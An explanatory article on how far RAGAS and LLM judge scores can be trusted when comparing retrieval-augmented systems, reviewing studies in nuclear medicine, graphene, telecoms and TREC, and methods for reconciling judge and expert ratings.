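A hospital choosing between two versions of its system needs a metric that gives the better version the higher average, even if some individual scores are inaccurate. Two studies, one of nuclear medicine manuals and one of graphene research, concluded that RAGAS is suitable for such comparisons despite its errors on single answers. This reasoning is statistically sound if the metric's errors don't favor one system over the other, but both studies were too small to show that RAGAS meets this condition.

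### Why an average can be right when single scores are wrong

Suppose the hospital runs its old and new versions on the same *n* questions and subtracts the old version's score from the new one's each time. The difficulty of a question affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. The average difference is then

$$\bar{D} = \delta + b + \bar{e}$$

where *δ* is the true difference in quality. The bias *b* is any advantage that the metric consistently gives one version for reasons other than quality, such as the length of its summaries. The last term is the average of the metric's errors on individual questions. If those errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, their average has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*, so it shrinks as the hospital adds questions. The bias does not.

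In this invented example, the new version is truly better by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *σ* is 0.3.

| Questions | Chance that the new version scores higher, no bias | The same, with a bias of 0.08 towards the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 46% |
| 20 | 77% | 33% |
| 200 | 99% | 8% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

On a single question, the unbiased metric scores the better version higher only slightly more often than chance, but over 200 questions it almost always does. With more questions, the biased metric becomes more likely to score the worse version higher.

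In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) compared metrics with experts' average scores for 17 summarization systems, with 100 outputs each, to estimate how much each kind of error contributes in practice. ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference, put 30% of system pairs in the wrong order. Nearly all of that error was bias, so scoring more summaries would not have helped.

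Wei and Jia assume that average human ratings are unbiased, but these averages are noisy when there are few ratings. In machine translation, the metric BERTScore ranked systems about as accurately as 600 human judgements per system would have. Detecting a difference of one point out of 100 would take at least 10,000 judgements, even if the raters never made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to RAGAS, but the figures don't, because the metrics studied are older than judge models.

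A correlation calculated within one system can't reveal bias for or against that system. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that tests of judge models on single responses overlook this important bias.

### Nuclear medicine manuals

*Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system* (Fukui, Kawata and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at a Japanese university hospital to answer questions from 40 of the hospital's imaging manuals. The researchers tested four configurations on 100 questions. Each configuration used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to write the answers, and either vector search alone or a hybrid search that also matched keywords.

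Two radiological technologists, with 25 and 5 years' experience in nuclear medicine, and a medical physicist with 15 years' experience rated every answer. They could see the reference answers and consult the manuals. They used a scale of 4 (ideal), 3 (appropriate but verbose), 2 (partially incomplete) and 1 (inappropriate). The researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100 and calculated RAGAS factual correctness with two judge models.

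| | GPT-4o, hybrid | GPT-4o, vector | GPT-3.5, hybrid | GPT-3.5, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the answers | 84.0 | 81.3 | 69.7 | 69.2 |
| Factual correctness, GPT-3.5 as judge | 67.7 | 65.7 | 52.5 | 49.3 |
| Factual correctness, GPT-4o mini as judge | 51.3 | 46.3 | 41.8 | 41.0 |
| ROUGE | 40.1 | 38.6 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| Similarity by edit distance | 20.3 | 18.9 | 31.5 | 30.0 |

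Factual correctness ranked the four configurations in the same order as the experts did, with either judge. For individual answers, its correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.50 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5 and 0.19 to 0.33 for GPT-4o. The experts liked most of GPT-4o's answers, so their ratings of those answers probably varied little, which would lower the correlation.

Some individual scores were plainly wrong. One question asked how subacute thyroiditis appears on a thyroid scan, and GPT-4o replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. This reply included nothing from the reference answer, and the experts rated it near the bottom of their scale, but the two judges gave it 0.67 and 0.57 out of 1 for factual correctness.

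A metric can correlate with expert ratings of individual answers and still rank whole systems differently from experts. The two text-matching measures, ROUGE and edit distance (the number of characters that must change to turn one text into another), correlated with the ratings of individual answers at 0.26 to 0.53, not much worse than factual correctness. But both scored GPT-3.5 well above GPT-4o, while the experts rated GPT-4o higher.

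The answers to a question about converting blood glucose units suggest why. GPT-3.5 wrote one sentence. GPT-4o explained that the manuals didn't cover the subject, gave the rule from general knowledge and added a worked example. Experts gave GPT-3.5 an average score of 0.22 and GPT-4o 0.78. Edit-distance similarity was 0.47 for GPT-3.5 but only 0.09 for GPT-4o, because most of GPT-4o's text had no counterpart in the short reference answer. If GPT-4o is usually wordier, this bias affects every question, and a larger test would have produced the same wrong order.

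Extra wording also affected scores for factual correctness. Fukui and colleagues examined questions that the two judges scored differently, and found that many needed only a short answer, such as the name of an item. The systems tended to add references to the source documents or repeat the question, and GPT-4o mini penalised these additions more harshly than GPT-3.5 or the experts did.

The default F1 score penalizes an added claim most when the answer is short. If the reference answer has one claim and the system's answer adds another, precision falls to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67. If the reference has ten claims and the answer adds one, F1 is still 0.95. The penalty doesn't change the ranking of systems that are about equally wordy. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 was 15 to 16 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only 5 to 9 with GPT-4o mini. The smaller lead would fit a penalty that fell mainly on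 GPT-4o.

### Why experts and context recall differed on the search

The experts rated the relevance of the retrieved passages significantly higher for hybrid search (56.3) than for vector search (49.2, *p* < 0.001). Context recall did not differ significantly between the two. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it was 86.9 for hybrid search and 85.7 for vector search. With GPT-4o mini, it was 84.9 for hybrid search and 75.9 for vector search.

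These results are compatible because the two scores measure different things. Useless passages don't lower context recall, but they did lower the experts' ratings, which ranged from "irrelevant" to "mostly optimal". Each search returned five passages of up to 2,000 tokens, so the results often included the sentence that answered the question, along with a lot of unhelpful text.

The answers also changed little with the search method. Hybrid search raised the experts' ratings of answers by 0.5 points for GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.80) and 2.7 points for GPT-4o (*p* = 0.48), so context recall may have been a better guide to answer quality than the experts' judgement of the passages. Testing whether RAGAS could detect the improvement that the experts saw in the passages would have required a score that penalises useless passages, such as the original context relevance.

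The experts' ratings also had weaknesses. Agreement between the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.36 and 0.59, although this measure counts near misses as full disagreements. The technologist with five years' experience had also helped to write the questions. To limit any bias, all three raters read every question and reference answer before they started. This technologist's ratings of the hybrid configurations still differed significantly from those of both colleagues, which did not differ significantly from each other.

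A rater who is equally strict with every system does not affect the ranking. But these raters differed clearly from one another on the hybrid configurations and not on the vector ones, so their rating habits could have affected the comparison between search methods, where the gaps were smallest.

### Graphene synthesis

In *Large language models in materials science*, Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026) asked whether metrics can detect the benefit of retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B answered 20 questions about making graphene, with and without passages from 300 research papers. Nine experts graded the answers from 0 to 10, with three experts per answer, and did not know which system had written each one.

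The researchers ran RAGAS factual correctness in recall mode and converted the result to the same 0 to 10 scale. They also had a plain judge model grade the answers using the experts' instructions. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases.

| | Experts | RAGAS | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 6.41 | 3.76 | 6.00 |
| Gain from retrieval, Gemini | 0.55 | 0.52 | Below zero |
| Gain from retrieval, Qwen | 1.00 | 1.03 | Close to zero |

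The plain judge's average score was close to the experts' average, but its scores did not show the gains seen in the experts' ratings. RAGAS matched those gains almost exactly, although its average was far below the experts'. BERTScore's average of 5.89 was also close to the experts', but its scores varied too little for this to be evidence of agreement.

The RAGAS average is low because a typical answer contained only 38% of the reference answer's claims. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since an expert could reasonably give a 6 to an answer that missed many of those claims but made other good points. The two scales measure different things, so a pass mark set on one would make no sense on the other. The close match in gains is therefore partly a coincidence, as one point is a tenth of the reference claims for RAGAS and a matter of judgement for the experts.

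Context recall was less successful. For one question, it scored zero even though the search had found relevant and correct passages. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the metric's failure to recognise specialist terms. It may also have happened because the experts wrote the reference answers from their own knowledge, without consulting the 300 papers, so a passage could be relevant and true without supporting any of the claims in those answers. For another question, about mechanisms, the search did fail, and someone has to read the passages to tell these cases apart.

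If two systems use the same passages, a metric that handles specialist terms poorly affects both equally. But it could bias a comparison of two search engines if one tends to return more technical papers.

### How strong is the evidence for "relative comparison"?

Fukui and colleagues conclude that RAGAS may be useful for comparing configurations, and Cho and colleagues recommend it for comparative studies but not for judging absolute performance. Both conclusions are plausible, but the results behind them are weaker than they look.

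The match with the experts' order in the nuclear medicine study is less impressive than it seems, because the four systems were two models, each combined with two search methods. A metric that ranked all four at random would match the experts about 4% of the time, since there are 24 possible orders. But a metric that recognised GPT-4o as the better model, and then favoured one search method at random for both models, would match them half the time. Even ROUGE and edit distance, which ranked the models the wrong way round, put hybrid search ahead for both.

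The experts' ratings also didn't establish that hybrid search produced better answers, so that part of the order may be wrong. The study therefore tested RAGAS on only one clear difference, between an older model and a much better one. RAGAS scored the better model higher, but with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the difference wasn't significant by the study's threshold. The Mayo Clinic ranking was a similarly easy test because one system was far behind.

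The graphene study's 20 questions are too few to measure the gains from retrieval precisely. Cho and colleagues give no intervals for the gains, but if the difference between an answer's score with retrieval and without it has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 2/√20, or about 0.45. The 95% interval for the gain in the experts' grades would then run from about −0.4 to 1.5 for Gemini and from 0.1 to 1.9 for Qwen. Gemini's interval includes zero, so even the experts' grades would not show that retrieval helped it. Another 20 questions would also be unlikely to reproduce a match as close as 0.52 and 0.55.

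The plain judge's failure is just as uncertain, because if its grades vary about as much, a measured gain of zero is compatible with a true gain of half a point. The study therefore doesn't show that RAGAS compares systems better than a simple request for a grade. With the same standard deviation, the researchers would need about 100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.55.

Both studies compared systems on factual correctness, which needs a reference answer, so their conclusion doesn't extend to faithfulness or answer relevance. Comparisons of many systems give stronger support to automated rankings. For one such comparison, at TREC in 2024, *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 between automated rankings and those of human assessors.

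### When a judge favours one system

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested current judge models on a larger scale, but on general chat rather than retrieval-augmented answers. They took 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous replies, and had five judge models pick the better reply in each pair. They ranked the nine systems that wrote the replies, once by the users' votes and once by each judge's choices.

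The rankings were compared using Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs, which is 36 for nine systems.

| Judge model | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
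| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual votes, but averaging their verdicts still produced almost the same ranking of systems as the voters'. For 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap in votes, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably. Opus could not reliably identify the favourite in eight of those pairs, and Luna could not in sixteen, even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

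Some of these failures came from bias. Opus and Sonnet tended to favour replies from Anthropic's models, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. The voters were ordinary users stating a preference, so a judge whose ranking differed from theirs was not necessarily wrong. But if a judge's ranking differed from that of a hospital's experts because of such a bias, scoring more summaries would not remove the difference. In the nuclear medicine study, GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers enough to change the order.

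Agreement between two judges is limited evidence that they are right. Flash-Lite and Haiku, which come from different companies, made the same mistake on the only clear pair they got wrong.

Length is another source of bias, particularly for long summaries. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a report by a participating team, suggests that one of the track's fully automated evaluations may have favoured longer responses. The team adds that length varied along with other features of the systems, so this isn't proof. Factual correctness in recall mode has the same weakness, because extra text can add matching claims but can't remove any. If retrieval made the graphene answers longer, some of the gain that RAGAS measured could have come from length.

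A system can also gain an unfair advantage by using the judge as a component. Suppose the hospital's new version has GPT-4o delete any statement it judges unsupported by the passages, and the hospital then measures faithfulness with GPT-4o. The score will rise even where GPT-4o is mistaken. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this circularity with BM25, a standard keyword search method. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score.

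### Better at what?

A single ranking can hide a trade-off. *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel, 2024) compared two systems at the chip maker Infineon, an ordinary retrieval-augmented system and one that also searched for several rewordings of each question. When both used keyword search, GPT-4o preferred the second system's answer for 49% of questions and the ordinary system's for 14.5%, with ties on the rest.

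Ratings by Infineon's staff were more mixed. The system with reworded searches gave significantly more complete answers, but it was significantly worse at keeping to the product the user had asked about. GPT-4o was instructed to consider comprehensiveness, depth and level of detail, so it probably gave completeness more weight. A hospital might well prefer the other system, because a patient is worse off with instructions for the wrong scan than with a brief answer. A hospital should therefore compare rankings separately for each quality.

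### Testing a metric on the comparisons it will be used for

Most teams use automated scores to compare versions that differ by one prompt or search setting. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually establish a judge's reliability on systems that differ more widely in ability, and they test judges on systems that are closer. The hospital should have its experts rate versions that differ about as much as its usual updates.

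The hospital can then count the pairs of versions that the metric ranks in the same order as the experts, leaving out any pair that the experts' ratings can't separate. Four versions give only six pairs, so this count will be imprecise. Comparing the scores for each question across versions uses more of the data. Two earlier studies that Brabant reviews found that it also distinguishes good metrics from poor ones better than comparing system averages.

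## Finding out who is right when metric and expert disagree

Suppose RAGAS marks "you may drink water until two hours before" as unsupported and a radiographer accepts it. RAGAS's judge model may have missed the sentence in the leaflet, or the radiographer may have relied on memory. Kappa counts both as the same disagreement, so someone has to check the statement again to find out which judgment was wrong. Teams that have done this found that many of the mistakes were in the human labels.

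### Reviewing the disagreements

Suppose the hospital's experts and RAGAS have each checked 400 statements against the retrieved passages:

| | Experts: supported | Experts: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **RAGAS: supported** | 320 | 15 |
| **RAGAS: unsupported** | 45 | 20 |

The 45 statements that only RAGAS rejected are either false alarms or errors that the experts overlooked. The 15 that only the experts rejected are either errors that RAGAS missed or statements that the experts judged too strictly. The hospital needs to review both groups to find all four kinds of mistake.

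In a larger study, the team would review a random sample from each group and scale up the results. If a new expert reviewed 15 statements from each group here and sided with RAGAS on 5 from the first group (45 statements) and 9 from the second (15 statements), RAGAS would be right on about 15 + 9 = 24 of the 60 disagreements, or 40%. Pooling the two samples would give 14 out of 30, or 47%, which is too high because the smaller group would count for too much.

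The team should also review some of the 340 statements on which RAGAS and the experts agreed. If both were wrong about 2 statements in a sample of 34, the full set would contain about 20 shared errors that comparing RAGAS with the experts would not reveal.

The new expert should see the same texts as the original raters and answer the same question, with "can't tell" as an option, without knowing either verdict. After giving a mark, the expert should see both verdicts and the reasons for them, and have a chance to change the mark. The team should record the marks from before and after this step. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what texts reveal about their speakers, likewise saw a model's output only after making their own judgement. The output was still useful, because the model had found some examples that people had overlooked.

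*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a riskier design. Two adjudicators re-examined hallucination labels and could see the original label and two models' reasons. If they could not agree, the majority of five labels decided. Two of those five came from the models under test, which should not help decide whether they were right.

The team can then sort the disagreements by cause and correct the instructions, the metric or the data. It should test the correction on new summaries, since a prompt adjusted to fit 30 disputed statements may work only on those 30.

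### The TREC 2024 support study

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It compared GPT-4o's judgments of long answers with citations to those of TREC's human assessors. The answers came from 45 submissions to the track and covered 36 topics taken from Bing searches, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships.

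The assessors and GPT-4o compared each sentence of an answer with the first passage that sentence cited. They chose "full support" if the passage backed everything in the sentence, "partial support" if it backed only some, and "no support" if it backed none. For 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

The researchers then took about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. The system rankings in the table come from a shorter paper by the same team, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025).

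| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o's label was more favourable | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-4o's label was less favourable | 13% | 8% |
| Kendall's tau between system rankings | 0.88 and 0.89 | 0.79 and 0.82 |
| In disagreements, new judge matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| In disagreements, new judge matched the assessor | 31% | 37% |

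The two tau values are for precision, which scores the citations, and recall, which also counts uncited sentences as unsupported. As with RAGAS in other studies, GPT-4o ranked whole systems much more reliably than it labelled single sentences. In 2025, the track's organisers used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, and Upadhyay and colleagues again found close agreement on systems but wide scatter on single topics.

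The new judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors. When Thakur and colleagues reread the disputed cases, they found that assessors had often missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, an assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Assessors also sometimes chose "full support" for a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they knew it was true. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, overlooked the ends of sentences, and wrongly gave "partial support" to passages that shared only a theme with the sentence.

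Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges of support. Their results show that the assessors' labels were a poor standard of truth, since the new judge matched them in the from-scratch disagreements about as often as random choice among the three labels would. The results are weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right, because the new judge was lenient and chose "full support" for half of the disputed sentences. By the published counts, always choosing "full support" would have matched GPT-4o in about 36% of the from-scratch disagreements and the assessors in 24%. Separate results for cases where GPT-4o was more and less favourable than the assessors would show how much of its advantage came from the new judge's leniency.

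Adding another model would not have settled the question. Llama 3.1 405B, given the same prompt, agreed with GPT-4o far more than the new human judge did (on the from-scratch topics, kappa was 0.60 versus 0.29). Both models chose "partial support" for about half of the disputed sentences, so their agreement may only reflect a shared tendency to choose that label.

### Better labels, or deference to the model?

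The rise from 56% to 72% could mean that GPT-4o's labels helped assessors notice things they would have missed. It could also mean that assessors accepted labels they would otherwise have rejected, or that the 14 topics were easier. The study can't separate these explanations, because no topic went through both procedures.

Raters who see a model's suggestions may well defer to them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Without suggestions, the majority of five workers applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same. The suggestions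 didn't save time. The effect at TREC was probably smaller, because themes are more a matter of opinion than whether a passage supports a sentence, and trained assessors may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do.

The 537 reviewed cases were all disagreements between assessors and GPT-4o, so they can't show how often assessors accepted its wrong labels. They do show how well assessors chose which labels to change. If assessors had overruled only clear mistakes, a new judge should usually have agreed with them, but the judge matched their label in 37% of cases and GPT-4o's in 52%. The judge's leniency may account for some of that gap.

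The system rankings don't show whether assessors deferred to GPT-4o. Deference should have made the rankings match more closely when assessors edited GPT-4o's labels, but they matched less closely. That could be noise, because the edited labels covered 14 topics rather than 22, which makes their averages less reliable.

A hospital that wants to save time by having raters edit a model's labels can test whether the raters defer to the model. It can replace some labels with wrong ones before the raters see them, then count how many the raters leave in place.

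### When a false alarm is a real error

People who check long texts often miss errors, which can make an accurate judge model look useless. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, which averaged eight sections each. The answers weren't specifically retrieval-augmented. The first annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, unanimously agreed on errors in only six sections. GPT-5 flagged five of those six but also many others, so only 2% of its flags were correct by this standard.

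Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. According to either group's verdicts, 90% of the errors GPT-5 flagged were real, but it missed 29% of the errors the medical experts identified and 20% of those the fact-checkers identified.

The 90% is probably too high, because the reviewers read GPT-5's comments before giving their final verdicts. When the researchers scored new GPT-5 outputs that no reviewer had seen, precision and recall were both lower. When two reviewers saw the same section, the medical experts agreed with each other 81% of the time and the fact-checkers 67%. In 12% of their initial judgements, the medical experts said they needed to do more research before deciding. A hospital should therefore let its new expert look things up, and have a second person review the hardest cases.

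### How RAGAS scores behave when retrieval is wrong

Some disagreements arise because a metric accurately measures something other than what the expert judged. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, tested this at Ericsson with 715 questions about technical standards for mobile networks. Their system passed only the top search result to the model, so they could compare answers based on the right passage with answers based on a wrong one. In this set-up, Mistral 7B wrote the answers and served as the judge.

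| RAGAS score | Right passage (502 questions) | Wrong passage (213 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Context relevance | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer relevance | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Factual correctness dropped sharply when the passage was wrong. Faithfulness stayed fairly high because an answer can accurately report a passage that doesn't help. Answer relevance hardly changed, but it varied far more with the embedding model. When the passage was right, answer relevance averaged 0.55 with the original embedding model after the researchers trained it on telecoms texts, and 0.90 with a different model.

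When the answering model was given the wrong passages, training it on telecoms questions raised its factual correctness to 0.36 and lowered its faithfulness to 0.58. Roychowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the model answering from its own knowledge. An expert would rate such an answer correct and RAGAS would rate it unsupported by the passages, and both ratings would be accurate.

Ericsson's specialists also marked the answers correct or wrong. Among answers with factual correctness above 0.7, they marked 87–96% correct, depending on the model that wrote them. For faithfulness above 0.7, the figure was 74–79%. Requiring both scores to be high added at most one percentage point compared with factual correctness alone. Combining the scores was more useful for finding bad answers. When both were below 0.3, the specialists marked 84–89% wrong, compared with 72–79% for low factual correctness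 alone.

Roychowdhury and colleagues conclude that the two scores are reliable enough to use in practice. This conclusion is more convincing for factual correctness than for faithfulness. If about three quarters of all the answers were correct, a high faithfulness score would be almost no help in judging whether a particular answer was correct. These percentages also exclude all answers that scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

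The team's most useful step was to change the RAGAS software to save the judge's statements and verdicts, because scores had conflicted with the specialists' ratings and the team couldn't tell why from the numbers alone. The saved output showed, for example, that of two replies beginning "NO ANSWER FOUND", one had received a faithfulness score of 0 and the other a score of 1. One correct answer scored 0 for faithfulness because the judge had split its single sentence into several statements and rejected them all.

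### From symptom to likely cause

The judge's saved verdicts and the experts' written reasons usually narrow down the cause of a disagreement.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness is high, but experts mark the summary wrong | Outdated source | The date and edition of the passage against the current rule |
| The metric rejects technical statements that experts accept | Specialist vocabulary | Whether the verdict changes when someone rewords the statement in plain language |
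| Longer answers lose points although experts like them | Verbosity | Precision and recall separately, then the score without the extra sentences |
| Many scores are exactly 0 or 1 | Abstentions | Whether those replies decline to answer |
| Experts disagree with each other as often as with the metric | Vague instructions | Whether two raters can explain the same borderline mark from the written rules |
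| Faithfulness is low, but experts mark the summary correct | The model answered from memory | Whether any document in the collection supports the statement |
| An expert rejects a statement that the passage contains | Hurried reading | Whether the expert can find the supporting sentence when asked to quote it |

A disagreement can have more than one possible cause, as with the zero for context recall in the graphene study.

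If the disagreement comes from vocabulary or vague instructions, the team can rewrite the judge's prompt. *RAGalyst* (2025) describes a tool that automatically adjusts the prompt until the judge's scores correlate strongly with human annotations. Its developers applied it to military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering.

### Do stronger judge models narrow the gap?

Most published comparisons used judge models from 2023 to 2025. Tests with 2026 models suggest that stronger judges make far fewer mistakes when checking short answers against evidence, but that bad labels can hide the improvement.

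In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models judge whether supplied evidence supported 3,000 answers, nearly all of them short. Measured against the dataset's labels, GPT-4.1 mini was right 86.1% of the time, GPT-6 88.4%, and the best model 89.9%, so accuracy seemed to level off. Within a subset of 240 answers, a member of the team then reviewed every case where GPT-6 or a cheaper judge disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the reviewer found that the label was wrong in 24 of them. With corrected labels, GPT-6's errors on the 240 answers fell from 32 to 4, which raised its accuracy to 98.3%. This figure may be slightly too high because, apart from some controls, nobody rechecked the answers on which both judges had matched the label.

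GPT-6 was also much better than GPT-4.1 mini at judgements that require working something out. On 350 pairs of answers that tested knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, it chose the right one 93.1% of the time, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. On another set of pairs, GPT-6's accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.8% to 90.1%, when the worse answer was written more elaborately.

The results for longer texts are less encouraging. On 400 summaries of documents, GPT-5.4 matched 69.3% of the labels and GPT-4.1 mini 69.0%. Nobody corrected those labels, so the judges' true accuracy may be higher. On 200 general replies with no reference text, GPT-5.4 matched 56.0% of the labels, barely above chance, yet its average stated confidence was 0.96.

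Larger models did have an advantage in a check of single sentences from summaries. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator rechecked 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing any earlier labels. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. Both models were released before 2026.

A stronger judge model may improve relevance judgments only modestly. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) used judge models to settle cases where two parts of a search system ranked documents differently. On a measure of how high it ranked the right document, the system scored 0.653 with GPT-5.5 and 0.629 with GPT-4.1 mini.

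A newer model can be a worse judge. In *RankJudge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 clearly outperformed Opus 4.7 at comparing conversations, whichever prompt the researchers gave the newer model. They think Opus 4.7 spent too little effort on each verdict. New judges can also be more lenient. When *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the judge of customer-service agents, pass rates rose by up to 17 percentage points. A hospital that changes its judge should therefore rescore some old summaries and review the new disagreements before it compares scores from before and after the change.

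A stronger judge should help with specialist terms, long sentences and persuasive but wrong answers. But if its texts give only the six-hour fasting rule, it can't find the four-hour one unless the hospital lets it consult the current manual. If the reference answer is wrong, a stronger judge will grade summaries against that wrong answer more consistently.

It also doesn't change formulas that penalise extra true statements or honest refusals. If the experts are told to assess truth and the judge is told to assess support, they will still disagree about every true statement that the passages don't support, even if both get better at judging.

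Experts also disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, so agreement in that study was limited by the experts' disagreement with each other. But in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts agreed 60% of the time on which of two research questions was less obvious, while agreement between experts and judge models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, was as low as 22%. The judges much more often preferred the questions GPT-5.5 had written. The researchers suspect that the judges rewarded wording that merely sounded like a gap in research.

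## Combining a small expert sample with many automated scores

A metric that disagrees with experts on single summaries may still be useful, depending on how the hospital uses its scores. A judge model that always scores seven points too high can show whether quality is rising or falling, but its score overstates how many summaries are correct. The hospital can use a small set of expert ratings to find out which uses are safe and to correct the automated average.

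### What evidence each use needs

Suppose the hospital's system has written 2,200 summaries. Experts mark a random 200 of them as pass or fail for accuracy, and a judge model marks all 2,200. On the 200 that both marked, the counts are:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 164 | 18 |
| **Judge fails** | 4 | 14 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 178 of the 200, or 89%. Whether that is good enough depends on the use.

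| Use | What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking one system over time | The judge's average error stays the same | Unchanged scores on a fixed set of old summaries, and a few new expert ratings each month |
| Comparing versions | The judge's errors don't favour one version | Expert ratings of both versions on the same questions |
| Screening summaries for review | The judge fails most of the bad summaries | The share of bad summaries that it fails, from a sample that includes ones it passed |
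| Reporting absolute quality | The size of the judge's average error is known | A random expert-rated sample of the summaries in the report |

This judge would be poor at screening. It failed only 14 of the 32 summaries that the experts failed, or 44% (Wilson interval 28% to 61%). If the hospital reviewed only the summaries that the judge failed, about one in ten of the rest would still be wrong. The 89% agreement hides this because most summaries are correct, so even a judge that passed every summary would agree with the experts 84% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also describes this problem.

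Tracking a system over time is less demanding, but the mix of questions also has to stay the same. If patients ask harder questions in December, the score may fall even though the system hasn't changed. When comparing versions, the main danger is bias, which scoring more summaries can't remove.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these checks establishes how much agreement is enough for a judge to replace human raters. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a yes/no test of whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as a member of that group does.

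The test needs at least three raters, who mark the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For three radiographers, it works as follows:

1. Leave out the first radiographer. For each summary, calculate how often the other two gave the same mark as the judge, and how often they gave the same mark as the radiographer who was left out.
2. Count the share of summaries on which the judge matched the other two at least as well as the radiographer did, and the share on which the radiographer matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count in both shares.
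3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the radiographer's share, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a *t*-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced figure. If it is, the judge "wins" against that radiographer.
5. Repeat for the other two, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

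The choice of allowance can change the result. Suppose that over 100 summaries the judge is closer to the other two radiographers on 4, the radiographer who was left out is closer on 12, and 84 are ties. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.88 and the radiographer's is 0.96. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge wins, even though the radiographer was closer three times as often. With an allowance of 0.1 it doesn't. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their time costs most, but their mistakes and the judge's may also matter most. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, including by the consequences of errors, and suggest requiring a higher winning rate where the stakes are high.

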